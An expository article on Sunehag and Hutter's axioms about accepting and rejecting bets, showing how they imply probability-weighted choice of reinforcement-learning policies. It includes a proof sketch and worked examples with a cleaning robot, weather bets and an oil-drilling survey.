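# Rationality axioms for choosing a policy by probability-weighted reward

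## Policies, environments and the expected-utility axioms

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents which act, observe what follows, and collect a numerical reward after each action. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over its whole run. If the designer knows how the agent's surroundings respond to every action, as in blackjack, the best plan can in principle be calculated. Usually nobody knows this, and the agent must choose a plan without knowing which of several possible worlds it is in. One standard approach is to give each possible world a probability and pick the plan with the highest probability-weighted reward. In *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) derived this approach from four axioms about the bets an agent accepts and rejects.

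### One robot, three houses

Sunehag and Hutter mention a cleaning robot that gains reward by collecting dust and loses it by falling down the stairs. Suppose such a robot has ten time steps. At each step it chooses an *action*: sweep the kitchen, sweep the landing, or stand still and photograph the landing. It then receives an *observation* (whatever its sensors register) and a *reward*. The robot might be in any of three houses. Sweeping the kitchen earns 2 per step in all of them. In the first house the landing is dusty, and sweeping it earns 4 per step. In the second the landing has less dust, and sweeping it earns only 1 per step. In the third the landing ends in an open stairwell, so the robot falls in on its first visit and earns nothing from then on. Taking the photograph earns 0 but shows which house the robot is in.

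The *history* at any moment is the record of every action so far and the observation and reward that followed it. An *environment* is a rule that gives the next observation and reward for every history and next action, or their probabilities if chance plays a part. A *policy* assigns an action to every possible history. In *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2015) write a policy as a function $\pi$ from histories to actions, and an environment as a function $\nu(o,r \mid h,a)$, the probability of observation $o$ and reward $r$ after history $h$ and action $a$. These probabilities are all 0 or 1 in a deterministic environment, such as each of the three houses.

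These definitions are very permissive. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* lets both the policy and the environment depend on the entire history, whereas much of reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, in which the present state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

Since a policy covers every contingency, the agent can replace all its later decisions with a single choice of policy before the first step. Game theorists call this single-choice version the normal form of the problem. The drawback is that the number of policies can be very large. With only two actions and two possible responses from the environment at each step, a ten-step policy has to specify an action for each of 1,023 possible histories of responses, which makes $2^{1023}$ policies.

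The *value* of a policy in an environment, $V^\pi_\nu$, is the expected total reward that the policy earns there. For the robot this is a plain sum over ten steps. When a run has no end, the sum may be infinite, and the usual repair is to discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V^\pi_\nu = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \right]$$

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, this can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$.

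The robot can choose among three policies. Under Stay, it sweeps the kitchen for all ten steps. Under Try, it goes straight to the landing, remains there if the first reward is 4, and returns to the kitchen if the first reward is 1. Under Look, it photographs the landing first, then spends the other nine steps on the landing if the landing is dusty and in the kitchen if not.

| Policy | Dusty landing | Thin dust | Open stairwell | Worst | Best | Plain average |
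|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Try | 40 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 19.7 |
| Look | 36 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 36 | 24 |

The first three numbers in a row make up that policy's *value vector*, with one entry for each environment. A robot that knew which house it was in could earn 40 in the first, 20 in the second and 20 in the third. But no policy has the value vector (40, 20, 20), because the robot takes its first action before observing anything, so that action has to be the same in all three houses.

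The robot picks Stay if it judges each policy by its worst case, Try if it judges each by its best case, and Look if it averages over the houses with equal weights. All three rules use the same table, and nothing in the table determines which rule the robot should use.

The policy with the highest average depends on the weights, which can be chosen freely. With weights of 0.5 on the dusty landing, 0.45 on thin dust and 0.05 on the stairwell, Try averages 28.55, against 27 for Look and 20 for Stay. With 0.1 on the dusty landing and 0.45 on each of the others, Stay wins narrowly, with 20 to Look's 19.8. An onlooker who sees the robot choose Stay therefore can't tell whether it is guarding against the worst case or averaging with a low weight on the dusty landing.

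Sunehag and Hutter accept this for an agent with only one task. Someone who orders from whichever pizza company they believe is more punctual doesn't need a number for how much more punctual it is. Sunehag and Hutter's argument for probabilities applies only when the agent must be ready for every possible assignment of rewards, because its choices across those assignments must then be consistent.

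### Earlier axioms for choice under uncertainty

Deriving a decision rule from conditions on preferences is much older than reinforcement learning. Decision theorists call the results *representation theorems*. Such a theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, there are utilities for outcomes, probabilities for events, or both, such that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first option has the higher expected utility (the probability-weighted sum of the utilities). The theorems differ in which of these numbers they assume and which they derive.

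John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in 1944, assumed the probabilities and derived the utilities. The options in their theorem are lotteries, which assign known probabilities to prizes. Write $L_1 \succsim L_2$ if the agent likes $L_1$ at least as well as $L_2$, and $L_1 \sim L_2$ if it is indifferent. Write $pL_1 + (1-p)L_3$ for the lottery that leads to $L_1$ with probability $p$ and to $L_3$ otherwise. In the version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the four axioms are:

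- *Completeness.* For any two lotteries, $L_1 \succsim L_2$ or $L_2 \succsim L_1$.
- *Transitivity.* If $L_1 \succsim L_2$ and $L_2 \succsim L_3$, then $L_1 \succsim L_3$.
- *Continuity.* If $L_1 \succsim L_2$ and $L_2 \succsim L_3$, then $L_2 \sim pL_1 + (1-p)L_3$ for some $p$ between 0 and 1 inclusive.
- *Independence.* For every $L_3$ and every $p$ above 0 and up to 1, $L_1 \succsim L_2$ exactly when $pL_1 + (1-p)L_3 \succsim pL_2 + (1-p)L_3$.

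Continuity lets us measure each prize's utility on a scale from 0 for the worst prize to 1 for the best. The choice of 0 and 1 is a convention, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. For any prize in between, there is some $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between getting that prize for certain and a gamble that gives the best prize with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. This $p$ is the prize's utility. Independence then guarantees that a lottery's utility is the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities.

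The "exactly when" in the independence axiom matters. In their introduction, Sunehag and Hutter state only one direction of the axiom, that a preference between two lotteries must not reverse when the agent mixes both with a third. This would allow an agent that prefers a certain win to every other lottery and is indifferent among the rest, from a 99 percent chance of winning down to no chance, even though no assignment of utilities fits such an agent. The looser wording doesn't affect their own theorem, which doesn't rely on this axiom.

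*VNM Theorem*, an entry by abramdemski on the forum LessWrong, describes von Neumann and Morgenstern's result as "best-average-case decision making". This does not yet help the robot much, because applying the theorem requires the probabilities of the three houses, which the robot lacks.

In 1954, Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities instead of assuming either. His options are acts, which assign a consequence to each possible state of the world. For example, cracking one more egg into the omelet leads to a large omelet if the egg is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten. Under his best-known axiom, the sure-thing principle, if two acts have the same consequences whenever some event doesn't happen, the agent's preference between them must depend only on their consequences if it does. From this and several further axioms, Savage obtained a single probability function and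 a utility function that is fixed except for its zero and its unit. This strong result requires strong assumptions. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, points out that for every outcome there has to be an act that brings it about in every state of the world. Some act must therefore make the agent very happy even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow, and the agent must have preferences about that act too. Savage also needs states whose likelihood doesn't depend on what the agent does. The robot's table meets this requirement, since sweeping changes what the robot observes but not which house it is in.

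Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, and de Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, both derived probabilities more directly, from bets. If an agent regards 60 cents as the fair price of a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, its probability of rain is 0.6. If the agent will also pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't rain, it spends $1.20 and gets back $1.00 whatever the weather. A bettor on the other side has made a "book" against the agent, and Ramsey held that any departure from the laws of probability leaves an agent open to this. The axioms in his essay yield utilities as well as probabilities, and Thoma notes that many decision theorists see the essay as a forerunner of Savage's theorem.

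Sunehag and Hutter reverse von Neumann and Morgenstern's problem by taking utilities as given and using axioms to derive probabilities for the environments. In reinforcement learning the utilities are the rewards, on a scale where a reward of 2 is exactly twice as good as a reward of 1. The theory is therefore closely related to Ramsey's and de Finetti's, and Sunehag and Hutter describe it as a formalization and extension of the betting-odds approach. They contrast it with the approach of the physicist Richard Cox, who in 1946 proposed axioms for degrees of belief directly, without mentioning choices. Axioms about bets concern only what the agent accepts and refuses, which an observer can in principle check. Cox's proof turned out not to be rigorous, and Joseph Halpern later published a counterexample to the theorem.

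### Rationality as consistency

Sunehag and Hutter, like von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage, use "rational" to mean internally consistent. A robot that prefers Try to Look, Look to Stay and Stay to Try is irrational in this sense, but a robot can rationally have any consistent goal, even falling into stairwells. Expected utility theory, as Thoma puts it, prescribes no particular ends and only rules out certain combinations of preferences. In *Decision Theory*, Steele and Stefánsson call this a minimal account of rationality, one that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. The idea goes back at least to Ramsey's 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, in which he gave up his earlier psychological reading of subjective probability and treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility.

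A consistent agent can still fail completely. If the robot puts a weight of 0.98 on the dusty landing and 0.01 on each of the other houses, it will choose Try. If the stairwell turns out to be open, it earns nothing, even though it has broken no axiom. Sunehag and Hutter (2015) recall an example of Hutter's in which one action leads to heaven (the maximum reward forever) and the other to hell (the minimum forever), and the agent can observe nothing beforehand that reveals which is which. They conclude that no agent can guarantee good outcomes in reinforcement learning this general.

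A consistent agent does not have to calculate with probabilities either. Sunehag and Hutter write that the decision maker might be a human, a dog, a computer or just a set of rules, and that its probabilities are implicit in the pattern of its choices. These probabilities might not be its beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* raises the possibility, in discussing Savage's theorem, that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms but have little to do with what it believes and desires. The same notes add that inference to the best explanation seems to favour the simpler reading, on which the derived numbers do reflect beliefs and desires.

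Ruling out preference cycles is not enough to single out the weighted average. The worst-case and best-case rules each rank policies by a single number, so neither can produce a cycle. Any flaw in them would have to appear in how an agent's answers to different bets combine, which is where Sunehag and Hutter begin. They consider a single event with finitely many outcomes and an agent that must accept or reject every possible list of rewards for those outcomes. If the agent's answers meet four conditions, one set of probabilities explains them all.

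A policy can be treated as a bet whose outcomes are environments, because its value vector lists its reward in each one. Preferring one policy to another means accepting the difference between their vectors as a bet. Look minus Stay is (16, −2, −2), a bet that gains 16 if the landing is dusty and loses 2 in either of the other houses. A robot that ranks policies by probability-weighted reward will take this bet whenever its probability for the dusty landing is above one ninth.

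The remaining step is to allow infinitely many environments, as a designer must do who wants one agent for every computable environment, like Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI. This creates a problem that doesn't arise with a finite number. An agent's choices may depend on the long-run average of an infinite list of rewards, one for each environment. No single environment affects that average, so no ordinary assignment of probabilities to the environments can describe such an agent.

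## How four axioms about bets imply probabilities

Suppose one of $m$ outcomes will occur and the agent doesn't know which. A bet is a list of $m$ real numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_m)$. An agent that accepts the bet receives $x_i$ if outcome $i$ occurs, so it loses $|x_i|$ if $x_i$ is negative. If the outcomes are dry weather and rain, in that order, an agent that accepts the bet $(1, -3)$ gains 1 if the day stays dry and loses 3 if it rains.

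The agent must have an answer to every such list, so the set of bets is all of $\mathbb{R}^m$. Let $Z$ be the set of bets the agent is willing to accept, and $\tilde{Z}$ the set it is willing to reject. A bet may belong to both sets, in which case the agent is indifferent between accepting and rejecting it.

### The axioms and the theorem

In their 2015 paper, Sunehag and Hutter call an agent strictly rational if it meets four conditions:

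- *Completeness.* Every bet is acceptable, rejectable or both: $Z \cup \tilde{Z} = \mathbb{R}^m$.
- *Symmetry.* A bet $x$ is acceptable exactly when $-x$ is rejectable.
- *Combination.* If $x$ and $y$ are acceptable, so is $\lambda x + \gamma y$ for all positive numbers $\lambda$ and $\gamma$.
- *Sure profit.* If every entry of $x$ is positive, then $x$ is acceptable and not rejectable.

If $x$ is the gambler's side of a bet, $-x$ is the bookmaker's. Completeness and symmetry mean that the agent will take at least one side of any bet. Sunehag and Hutter write that completeness really describes the setting, since the agent must always choose at least one of accept and reject. This is fair as long as rejecting a bet only means declining it. Symmetry is a stronger requirement, because an agent that declines $(1, -3)$ must be willing to take $(-1, 3)$. Sunehag and Hutter weaken symmetry later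 in the same paper to allow optimistic agents.

They defend combination by arguing that $\lambda x$ is a multiple of the same bet, and that two acceptable bets should be acceptable together. Their argument is easier to believe about rewards than about money, since a person who would risk 10 dollars at good odds might refuse to risk 10 million at the same odds.

The theorem says that for any agent satisfying the four axioms there are numbers $p_1, \dots, p_m$, none of them negative, such that

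$$\Big\{x : \sum_i p_i x_i > 0\Big\} \;\subseteq\; Z \;\subseteq\; \Big\{x : \sum_i p_i x_i \ge 0\Big\}.$$

If we also require the numbers to sum to one, the list is unique. The agent thus accepts every bet with a positive probability-weighted sum and refuses every bet with a negative one. It may accept or refuse a bet whose sum is exactly zero.

Each axiom rules out some agents that satisfy the other three. An agent that judges bets by their worst case accepts only those that cannot lose, so it rejects both $(1, -3)$ and $(-1, 3)$, which violates symmetry. (If we say that it neither accepts nor rejects these bets, it violates completeness instead.) An agent that judges bets by their best case accepts both $(1, -3)$ and $(-3, 1)$ but rejects their sum, $(-2, -2)$, which violates combination. An agent that both accepts and rejects every bet violates only sure profit.

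The 2011 axioms differ slightly in wording. In that version, Sunehag and Hutter describe the agent by the single set $Z$, whereas the 2015 definition of a decision maker uses the pair $(Z, \tilde{Z})$. The pair allows an agent to neither accept nor reject some bet, which completeness then forbids. The 2011 version of combination also allows $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ to be zero, but this changes nothing. Completeness already makes the zero bet acceptable or rejectable, and symmetry makes it both because the other side of the zero bet is also the zero bet.

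The change to the last axiom has a small consequence. The 2011 axioms require the agent to accept every bet that cannot lose, including $(1, 0)$, which pays 1 in dry weather and nothing in rain. The 2015 axioms only require it to accept bets that win in every outcome. Under the 2015 axioms, an agent that gives dry weather probability zero may therefore turn down $(1, 0)$, a chance of a reward with no risk of loss, and accept $(-1, 0)$, a chance of a loss with nothing to gain. Under the 2011 axioms, it must be willing to accept $(1, 0)$, although it may still be indifferent to it.

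### Two outcomes

With two outcomes, the theorem can be drawn on a graph. Each bet is a point, with its reward in dry weather on the horizontal axis and its reward in rain on the vertical axis. Bets that profit in both kinds of weather fill the upper right quadrant, and bets that lose in both fill the lower left.

Combination lets the agent multiply any acceptable bet by any positive number, so its answer is the same for every bet on a ray from the origin. The agent accepts everything in the upper right quadrant and refuses everything in the lower left, so its answer must change somewhere as the ray turns clockwise from one to the other. It changes only once, because if the agent accepts two directions less than half a turn apart, combination makes it accept every direction between them. Turning anticlockwise gives a second change, which symmetry puts exactly opposite the first. The edge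 of $Z$ is therefore a straight line through the origin, and the slope of that line fully describes the agent's opinion about the weather.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to $(1, -3)$. Then the line runs through $(1, -3)$ and $(-1, 3)$, and the agent accepts everything above it, which means every bet with $3x_1 + x_2 > 0$. Dividing by 4 turns the coefficients into probabilities, $p = (3/4, 1/4)$. The bet $(2, -5)$ is then worth

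$$\tfrac{3}{4} \cdot 2 - \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 5 = 0.25,$$

and the agent accepts it.

The axioms give the same answer without using probability. Since the agent accepts $(1, -3)$, it accepts 1.9 times that bet, $(1.9, -5.7)$. Adding the sure profit $(0.1, 0.7)$ gives $(2, -5)$, which the agent must also accept by combination. It can't also be willing to reject $(2, -5)$, because then it would accept the other side, $(-2, 5)$, and adding $(1.9, -5.7)$ to that gives $(-0.1, -0.7)$, a loss whatever the weather. An agent that accepted this loss would, by symmetry, be willing to reject $(0.1, 0.7)$, which the sure-profit axiom forbids.

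The agent must reject the slightly worse bet $(3, -10)$, which is worth $-0.25$. The agent accepts $(-1, 3)$ because it is indifferent to $(1, -3)$. If it also accepted $(3, -10)$, adding 3.1 times $(-1, 3)$ would again give $(-0.1, -0.7)$, a loss either way.

### The proof for any number of outcomes

The boundary of $Z$ is a plane with three outcomes. With $m$ outcomes it is a *hyperplane*, the set of all $x$ with $p_1x_1 + \dots + p_mx_m = 0$, where the coefficients $p_i$ are fixed and not all zero. Sunehag and Hutter derive this hyperplane from the shape of $Z$.

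Combination makes $Z$ a *convex cone*, a set that contains all positive multiples and all sums of its members. By symmetry, the rejectable bets are the negatives of the acceptable ones, so $\tilde{Z}$ is $-Z$, the same cone reflected through the origin. By completeness, $Z$ and $-Z$ together cover the whole space. $Z$ alone does not cover it, because the agent won't reject the sure profit $(1, \dots, 1)$ and so, by symmetry, doesn't accept $(-1, \dots, -1)$.

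The two cones can share boundary points, as the line through $(1, -3)$ showed, but they can't share an interior point (a point with a small ball around it that lies entirely inside the set). Suppose a bet $x$ were in the interior of both. Some small ball around $x$ would lie in $Z$. The bet $-x$ would also be in $Z$, because $x$ is in $-Z$. Adding $-x$ to every bet in the ball gives a ball around the origin, and by combination every bet in this new ball is acceptable. Every possible bet is a positive multiple of some bet in the new ball, so the agent would accept everything, including $(-1, \dots, -1)$, which contradicts the previous paragraph.

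Neither interior is empty, since a bet close enough to a sure profit is itself a sure profit. The two interiors are also open, convex and disjoint, so by a theorem of Hermann Minkowski some hyperplane separates them. (Sunehag and Hutter cite the Hahn-Banach theorem, a generalization that also covers infinitely many outcomes, although there the result need not be a weighted sum.) This gives coefficients $p_i$, not all zero, and a constant $c$ such that $\sum p_i x_i \ge c$ for every $x$ in the interior of $Z$ and $\sum p_i x_i \le c$ for every $x$ in the interior of $-Z$. The constant must be zero, because a bet in either interior stays there as we shrink it towards the origin, while its weighted sum goes to zero.

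We still have to show that $Z$ fills its whole side of the hyperplane. Sunehag and Hutter do this in one sentence, so we fill in the details here. If we add a small $\varepsilon > 0$ to every entry of an acceptable bet $z$, the new bet is in the interior of $Z$, because adding $z$ to a small ball of sure profits gives a ball of acceptable bets. Its weighted sum is therefore at least zero. Letting $\varepsilon$ go to zero shows that the weighted sum of $z$ is also at least zero, so the agent accepts no bet with a negative sum. If a bet $x$ has a positive sum, then $-x$ has a negative sum, so the agent doesn't accept $-x$. By symmetry it doesn't reject $x$, and by completeness it must accept $x$.

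Finally, no coefficient is negative. The bet that pays 1 on outcome $i$ and $\varepsilon$ on every other outcome is a sure profit, so its weighted sum is at least zero. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, this sum approaches $p_i$. Dividing the coefficients by their total makes them probabilities, and a guaranteed reward of 1 is then worth 1.

### Unique probabilities, free ties

Only one list of probabilities fits a given agent, because for any two lists, some bet has positive value under one and negative value under the other. If dry weather has probability 0.75, the bet $(1, -2.6)$ is worth 0.1. If it has probability 0.7, the same bet is worth $-0.08$. The agent's choice to accept or refuse this bet therefore rules out one of the two lists.

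The same thing works for any two different lists $p$ and $q$. Let

$$x_i = p_i - q_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(p_j^2 - q_j^2\right).$$

This bet is worth $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$ under $p$ and minus that amount under $q$, so an agent using $p$ should accept it and an agent using $q$ should refuse it.

An observer can also measure $p_i$ by offering the agent a ticket that pays 1 if outcome $i$ occurs. The agent buys at any price below $p_i$ and declines at any price above it, so ten offers, each priced at the midpoint of the remaining range, narrow $p_i$ to an interval of width 1/1024.

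The agent's probabilities don't determine its decisions on bets worth exactly zero. When $p = (1/2, 1/2)$, the bets $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ are both worth zero. One agent may be indifferent to them, another may accept the first and refuse the second, and a third may do the reverse. All three agents satisfy all four axioms and have the same $p$.

The axioms imply that a strictly rational agent finds the zero bet both acceptable and rejectable, but they allow other bets to be both as well. For example, an agent may be willing to accept every bet with $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and to reject every bet with $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, which makes $(1, -1)$ both acceptable and rejectable. This agent meets all four conditions. Every bet falls into at least one of the two sets, and changing the signs of both entries turns an acceptable bet into a rejectable one. Positive combinations of acceptable bets still have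 a sum of at least zero. A sure profit has a positive sum, so the agent accepts it and does not reject it. Sunehag and Hutter mistakenly write in the 2015 paper that only the zero bet can be both, but this doesn't affect the theorem, because the proof never uses the claim.

The remark would be true only with an added axiom that forbids indifference to any bet except zero. The agent would then have to break every tie, and with three or more outcomes it cannot do so arbitrarily. Let $p = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4)$. The bets $(1, -1, -1)$, $(-1, 2, 0)$ and $(0, 1, -1)$ all have expected value zero, and the third is the sum of the other two. An agent that accepts the first two and refuses the third violates combination, even though each choice is consistent with its probabilities.

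One consistent method is to keep a second list of weights for when the first gives zero, and a third for when the second also gives zero. For example, the agent could accept a tied bet if its first entry is positive, refuse it if that entry is negative, and use the sign of the second entry if the first is zero. It would accept both $(1, -1, -1)$ and $(0, 1, -1)$, and refuse $(-1, 2, 0)$. Such a sequence of lists is called a *lexicographic probability*, because a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then their second, and so on.

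Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues (2017), in *A polarity theory for sets of desirable gambles*, show that this pattern is general. They consider sets of desirable bets that leave out the zero bet, contain exactly one side of every other bet, and satisfy conditions much like combination and sure profit. Every such set comes from a lexicographic probability. One of their examples shows that the later lists in the sequence need not be unique. In the case above, the second list is in effect $(1, 0, 0)$, but $(3/4, 1/8, 1/8)$ would lead to the same decisions, because it is halfway between $(1, 0, 0)$ and $p$, and $p$ contributes nothing to a tied bet.

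Van Camp, De Cooman and Miranda (2017), in *Lexicographic choice functions*, arrive at the same structure from a condition on larger menus, which requires that adding mixtures of a menu's options never rules out an option the agent would otherwise have chosen. They prove that an agent whose choices all follow from pairwise comparisons meets this condition exactly when a lexicographic probability represents its choices.

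A continuity axiom would remove the freedom over ties. The lecture slides *De Finetti and the Dutch books* include one among de Finetti's conditions, which requires the set of bets at least as good as any given bet to contain its boundary. For bets at least as good as zero, this means that $Z$ contains its boundary hyperplane, so the agent is indifferent to every bet worth exactly zero. Sunehag and Hutter obtain their probabilities without such an axiom and lose only a rule for ties.

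### Choosing between two bets

The comparison of Look with Stay used the difference between the two policies as a bet. For any two bets $x$ and $y$, Sunehag and Hutter define preferring $x$ to $y$ as finding $x - y$ acceptable, provided that the choice doesn't affect which outcome occurs.

If the probabilities are 3/4 for dry weather and 1/4 for rain, $x = (4, 0)$ has an expected reward of 3 and $y = (2, 5)$ has an expected reward of 2.75. The agent prefers $x$ because it accepts the difference $x - y = (2, -5)$, which has an expected reward of 0.25. In general, the expected reward of $x - y$ is the expected reward of $x$ minus that of $y$, so the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected reward. Given more than two options, it picks the one with the highest expected reward.

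This definition also makes a separate transitivity axiom unnecessary. If the agent prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, it accepts both $x - y$ and $y - z$. By combination it accepts their sum, $x - z$, so it prefers $x$ to $z$.

Conversely, accepting or rejecting $x$ is the same as choosing between $x$ and the zero bet. Sunehag and Hutter conclude that an agent that can accept or reject single bets can also choose between two bets, and vice versa. Their 2011 and 2015 papers treat ties slightly differently. In the 2011 paper, one bet counts as at least as good as another if their difference is in $Z$, so the agent's way of breaking ties carries over to its preferences. The 2015 paper also allows the difference to be on the boundary of $Z$, so any two bets with equal expected rewards count as equally good.

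The definition makes the substantial assumption that only the difference between two options matters. If the agent receives the same extra bet $z$ whichever option it chooses, its preference can't change, because $(x + z) - (y + z)$ is just $x - y$. The slides on de Finetti list this as a separate axiom, additivity. Van Camp and colleagues note that if an agent ranks options by whether their difference lies in a convex cone, adding the same bet to both options or multiplying both by the same positive number never changes the ranking. They also note that any partial order with these two properties comes from a cone.

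The worst-case and best-case rules both violate additivity, as the cleaning robot from earlier shows. Its policy Stay had the values $(20, 20, 20)$ in the three houses, and Look had $(36, 18, 18)$. The worst-case rule ranks Stay higher, by 20 to 18, and the best-case rule ranks Look higher, by 36 to 20. Now suppose the robot also loses 20 in the first house and gains 10 in each of the others, whichever policy it follows. Stay becomes $(0, 30, 30)$ and Look becomes $(16, 28, 28)$. The worst-case rule now ranks Look higher, by 16 to 0, and the best-case rule ranks Stay higher, by 30 to 28. Both rankings reverse, although switching from Stay to Look still gains 16 in the first house and loses 2 in each of the others. The switch is therefore worth the same in both cases to an agent with fixed probabilities. A cautious robot could argue that it makes sense to protect itself in the first house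 now that the worst outcome is there.

### What makes the probabilities implicit

An agent can have the theorem's probabilities without ever calculating with them. Suppose a robot remembers four past days, three dry and one wet. When offered a bet on tomorrow's weather, it adds up what the bet would have earned on those days and accepts if the total is not negative. For $(2, -5)$ the total is $2 + 2 + 2 - 5 = 1$, so it accepts. The robot stores no probability of rain, but its total for a bet $(x_1, x_2)$ is always $3x_1 + x_2$. It therefore makes the same choices as an agent that believes dry weather has probability 3/4 and accepts every tied bet. In Sunehag and Hutter's terms, the robot has implicit probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4.

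The robot's choices have two possible explanations. It may be three times as confident of dry weather as of rain, or it may consider the two equally likely but care three times as much about rewards on dry days. In both cases it would weigh $3x_1$ against $x_2$ and give the same answer to every bet. Sunehag and Hutter's setting rules out the second explanation by assuming that a reward of 1 is equally good in every outcome, but someone who sees only the robot's choices can't check that assumption. The goal of the paper *qualitative grounds of quantitative probability* is a representation theorem in which the probabilities reflect which outcomes the agent is more confident of, and the ratios between them are also meaningful.

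Another problem, which Neth (2023) raises in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, is that the standard representation theorems apply only to agents that satisfy strong rationality assumptions. Suppose we give the robot with four memories one extra rule, never to risk losing more than 10. It now refuses $(5, -12)$, whose total over the four memories is $15 - 12 = 3$, and it still refuses the other side, $(-5, 12)$, whose total is $-3$. Refusing both sides violates symmetry, so Sunehag and Hutter's theorem assigns no probabilities to the robot, even though the robot treats every bet with stakes below 10 exactly as before. Neth offers a representation theorem with weaker rationality assumptions, aiming to ascribe probabilities to agents that the standard theorems leave out.

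## From bets to policies: weights on environments

A policy's value vector is a bet on which environment is real, as the comparison of Look with Stay showed. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) write $R_{ij}$ for the total reward that policy $i$ earns in environment $j$, so policy $i$ is the bet $(R_{i1}, \dots, R_{im})$.

If an agent's answers to all bets on the environment satisfy the four axioms, the theorem gives it probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$ for the environments, and it chooses a policy

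$$i^* \in \arg\max_i \sum_j p_j R_{ij}.$$

AIXI follows this rule with one particular choice of weights.

### Paying for information

Suppose an agent controls a plot of land and assigns probability 0.5 to there being oil underneath, 0.3 to water and 0.2 to dry rock. Leasing the plot to a farmer earns 4 in every case. Drilling earns 10 if there is oil and nothing otherwise, and rules out a lease. A survey costs 1 and shows whether there is oil. The agent compares three policies: leasing the plot (Safe), drilling at once (Gamble), and paying for the survey, then drilling if there is oil and leasing if there isn't (Test-first).

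| Policy | Oil (0.5) | Water (0.3) | Rock (0.2) | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gamble | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Test-first | 9 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Switching from Gamble to Test-first is the bet $(-1, 3, 3)$, which is worth $-0.5 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 1$, so the agent accepts it.

None of the axioms is about curiosity, and the survey by itself does nothing except reduce the reward by 1. Test-first wins because a policy includes what the agent will do after each survey result, so its value vector already includes the benefit of knowing that result. Without the loss of 1, the vector would be $(10, 4, 4)$, worth 7. That is 2 more than Gamble, the best policy without a survey, so the agent would choose Test-first as long as the survey reduced the reward by less than 2.

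The weights determine whether the survey is worth buying. If oil has probability $p$, Safe is worth 4, Gamble $10p$ and Test-first $3 + 6p$, so the agent buys the survey when $p$ is between 1/6 and 3/4. At $p = 0.8$ it drills at once, because Gamble is worth 8 and Test-first 7.8. A free survey can never lower the agent's expected reward, because the agent can take the survey and ignore the result.

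All this assumes the agent plans for its whole run. In their 2015 paper, Sunehag and Hutter recommend the strict axioms for agents that can do so, and warn that an agent maximizing over a shorter horizon is likely to explore too little. Suppose the oil pays 1 a year for ten years and the lease pays 0.4 a year. An agent that counts only the first three years values Gamble at 1.5, Safe at 1.2 and Test-first at 1.1, so it drills without a survey.

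### When the action changes the outcome

In the 2011 axioms paper, Sunehag and Hutter also give a more direct method that needs no list of environments. Suppose actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ each have their own possible outcomes, with $a_1$ paying $x_i$ if its outcome is $i$ and $a_2$ paying $y_k$ if its outcome is $k$. The agent's choice affects what happens, so the two options are no longer bets on the same event. Sunehag and Hutter treat the actions as two separate environments and imagine one observation from each. They define the agent as preferring $a_1$ with $x$ to $a_2$ with $y$ exactly when it accepts the bet that pays $x_i - y_k$ on the pair of outcomes $(i, k)$.

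They conclude that there are non-negative numbers $p_i$ and $q_k$ such that the agent chooses $a_1$ if $\sum p_i x_i > \sum q_k y_k$ and $a_2$ if the inequality is reversed. The numbers $p_i$ act as the probabilities of the outcomes given $a_1$, and the $q_k$ as those given $a_2$.

Their very short proof finds $p$ by comparing bets under $a_1$ with the zero bet under $a_2$, and $q$ by comparing bets under $a_2$ with the zero bet under $a_1$. These comparisons alone don't put $p$ and $q$ on the same scale. For example, an agent that counts every reward after $a_2$ double prefers $a_1$ when $\sum p_i x_i > 2\sum q_k y_k$, so it picks a guaranteed 2 from $a_2$ over a guaranteed 3 from $a_1$. Comparisons with the zero bet can't reveal the doubling, since doubling a sum never changes its sign.

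The definition of preference rules it out, because $3 - 2 = 1$ is a sure profit on every pair of outcomes. To get the common scale in general, apply the theorem to bets on pairs. This gives a joint distribution $r_{ik}$, and the bet $x_i - y_k$ is worth

$$\sum_{i,k} r_{ik}(x_i - y_k) = \sum_i p_i x_i - \sum_k q_k y_k, \qquad p_i = \sum_k r_{ik}, \quad q_k = \sum_i r_{ik}.$$

Both lists come from the same joint distribution, so each sums to one.

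This derivation assumes that the agent has an opinion on every bet about the pair, such as a bet that pays 1 if both actions would lead to the same outcome. Nobody could settle that bet, because the agent takes only one of the actions and nobody can observe what the other would have led to.

The result doesn't depend on such bets, because we can restrict the axioms to bets of the form $x_i - y_k$. Sums, multiples and negatives of these bets have the same form, so the separating hyperplane still exists and gives a rule $\sum p_i x_i - \sum q_k y_k$. Adding 1 to every $x_i$ and every $y_k$ leaves the bet unchanged, so it must also leave the rule's value unchanged, which forces $\sum p_i = \sum q_k$.

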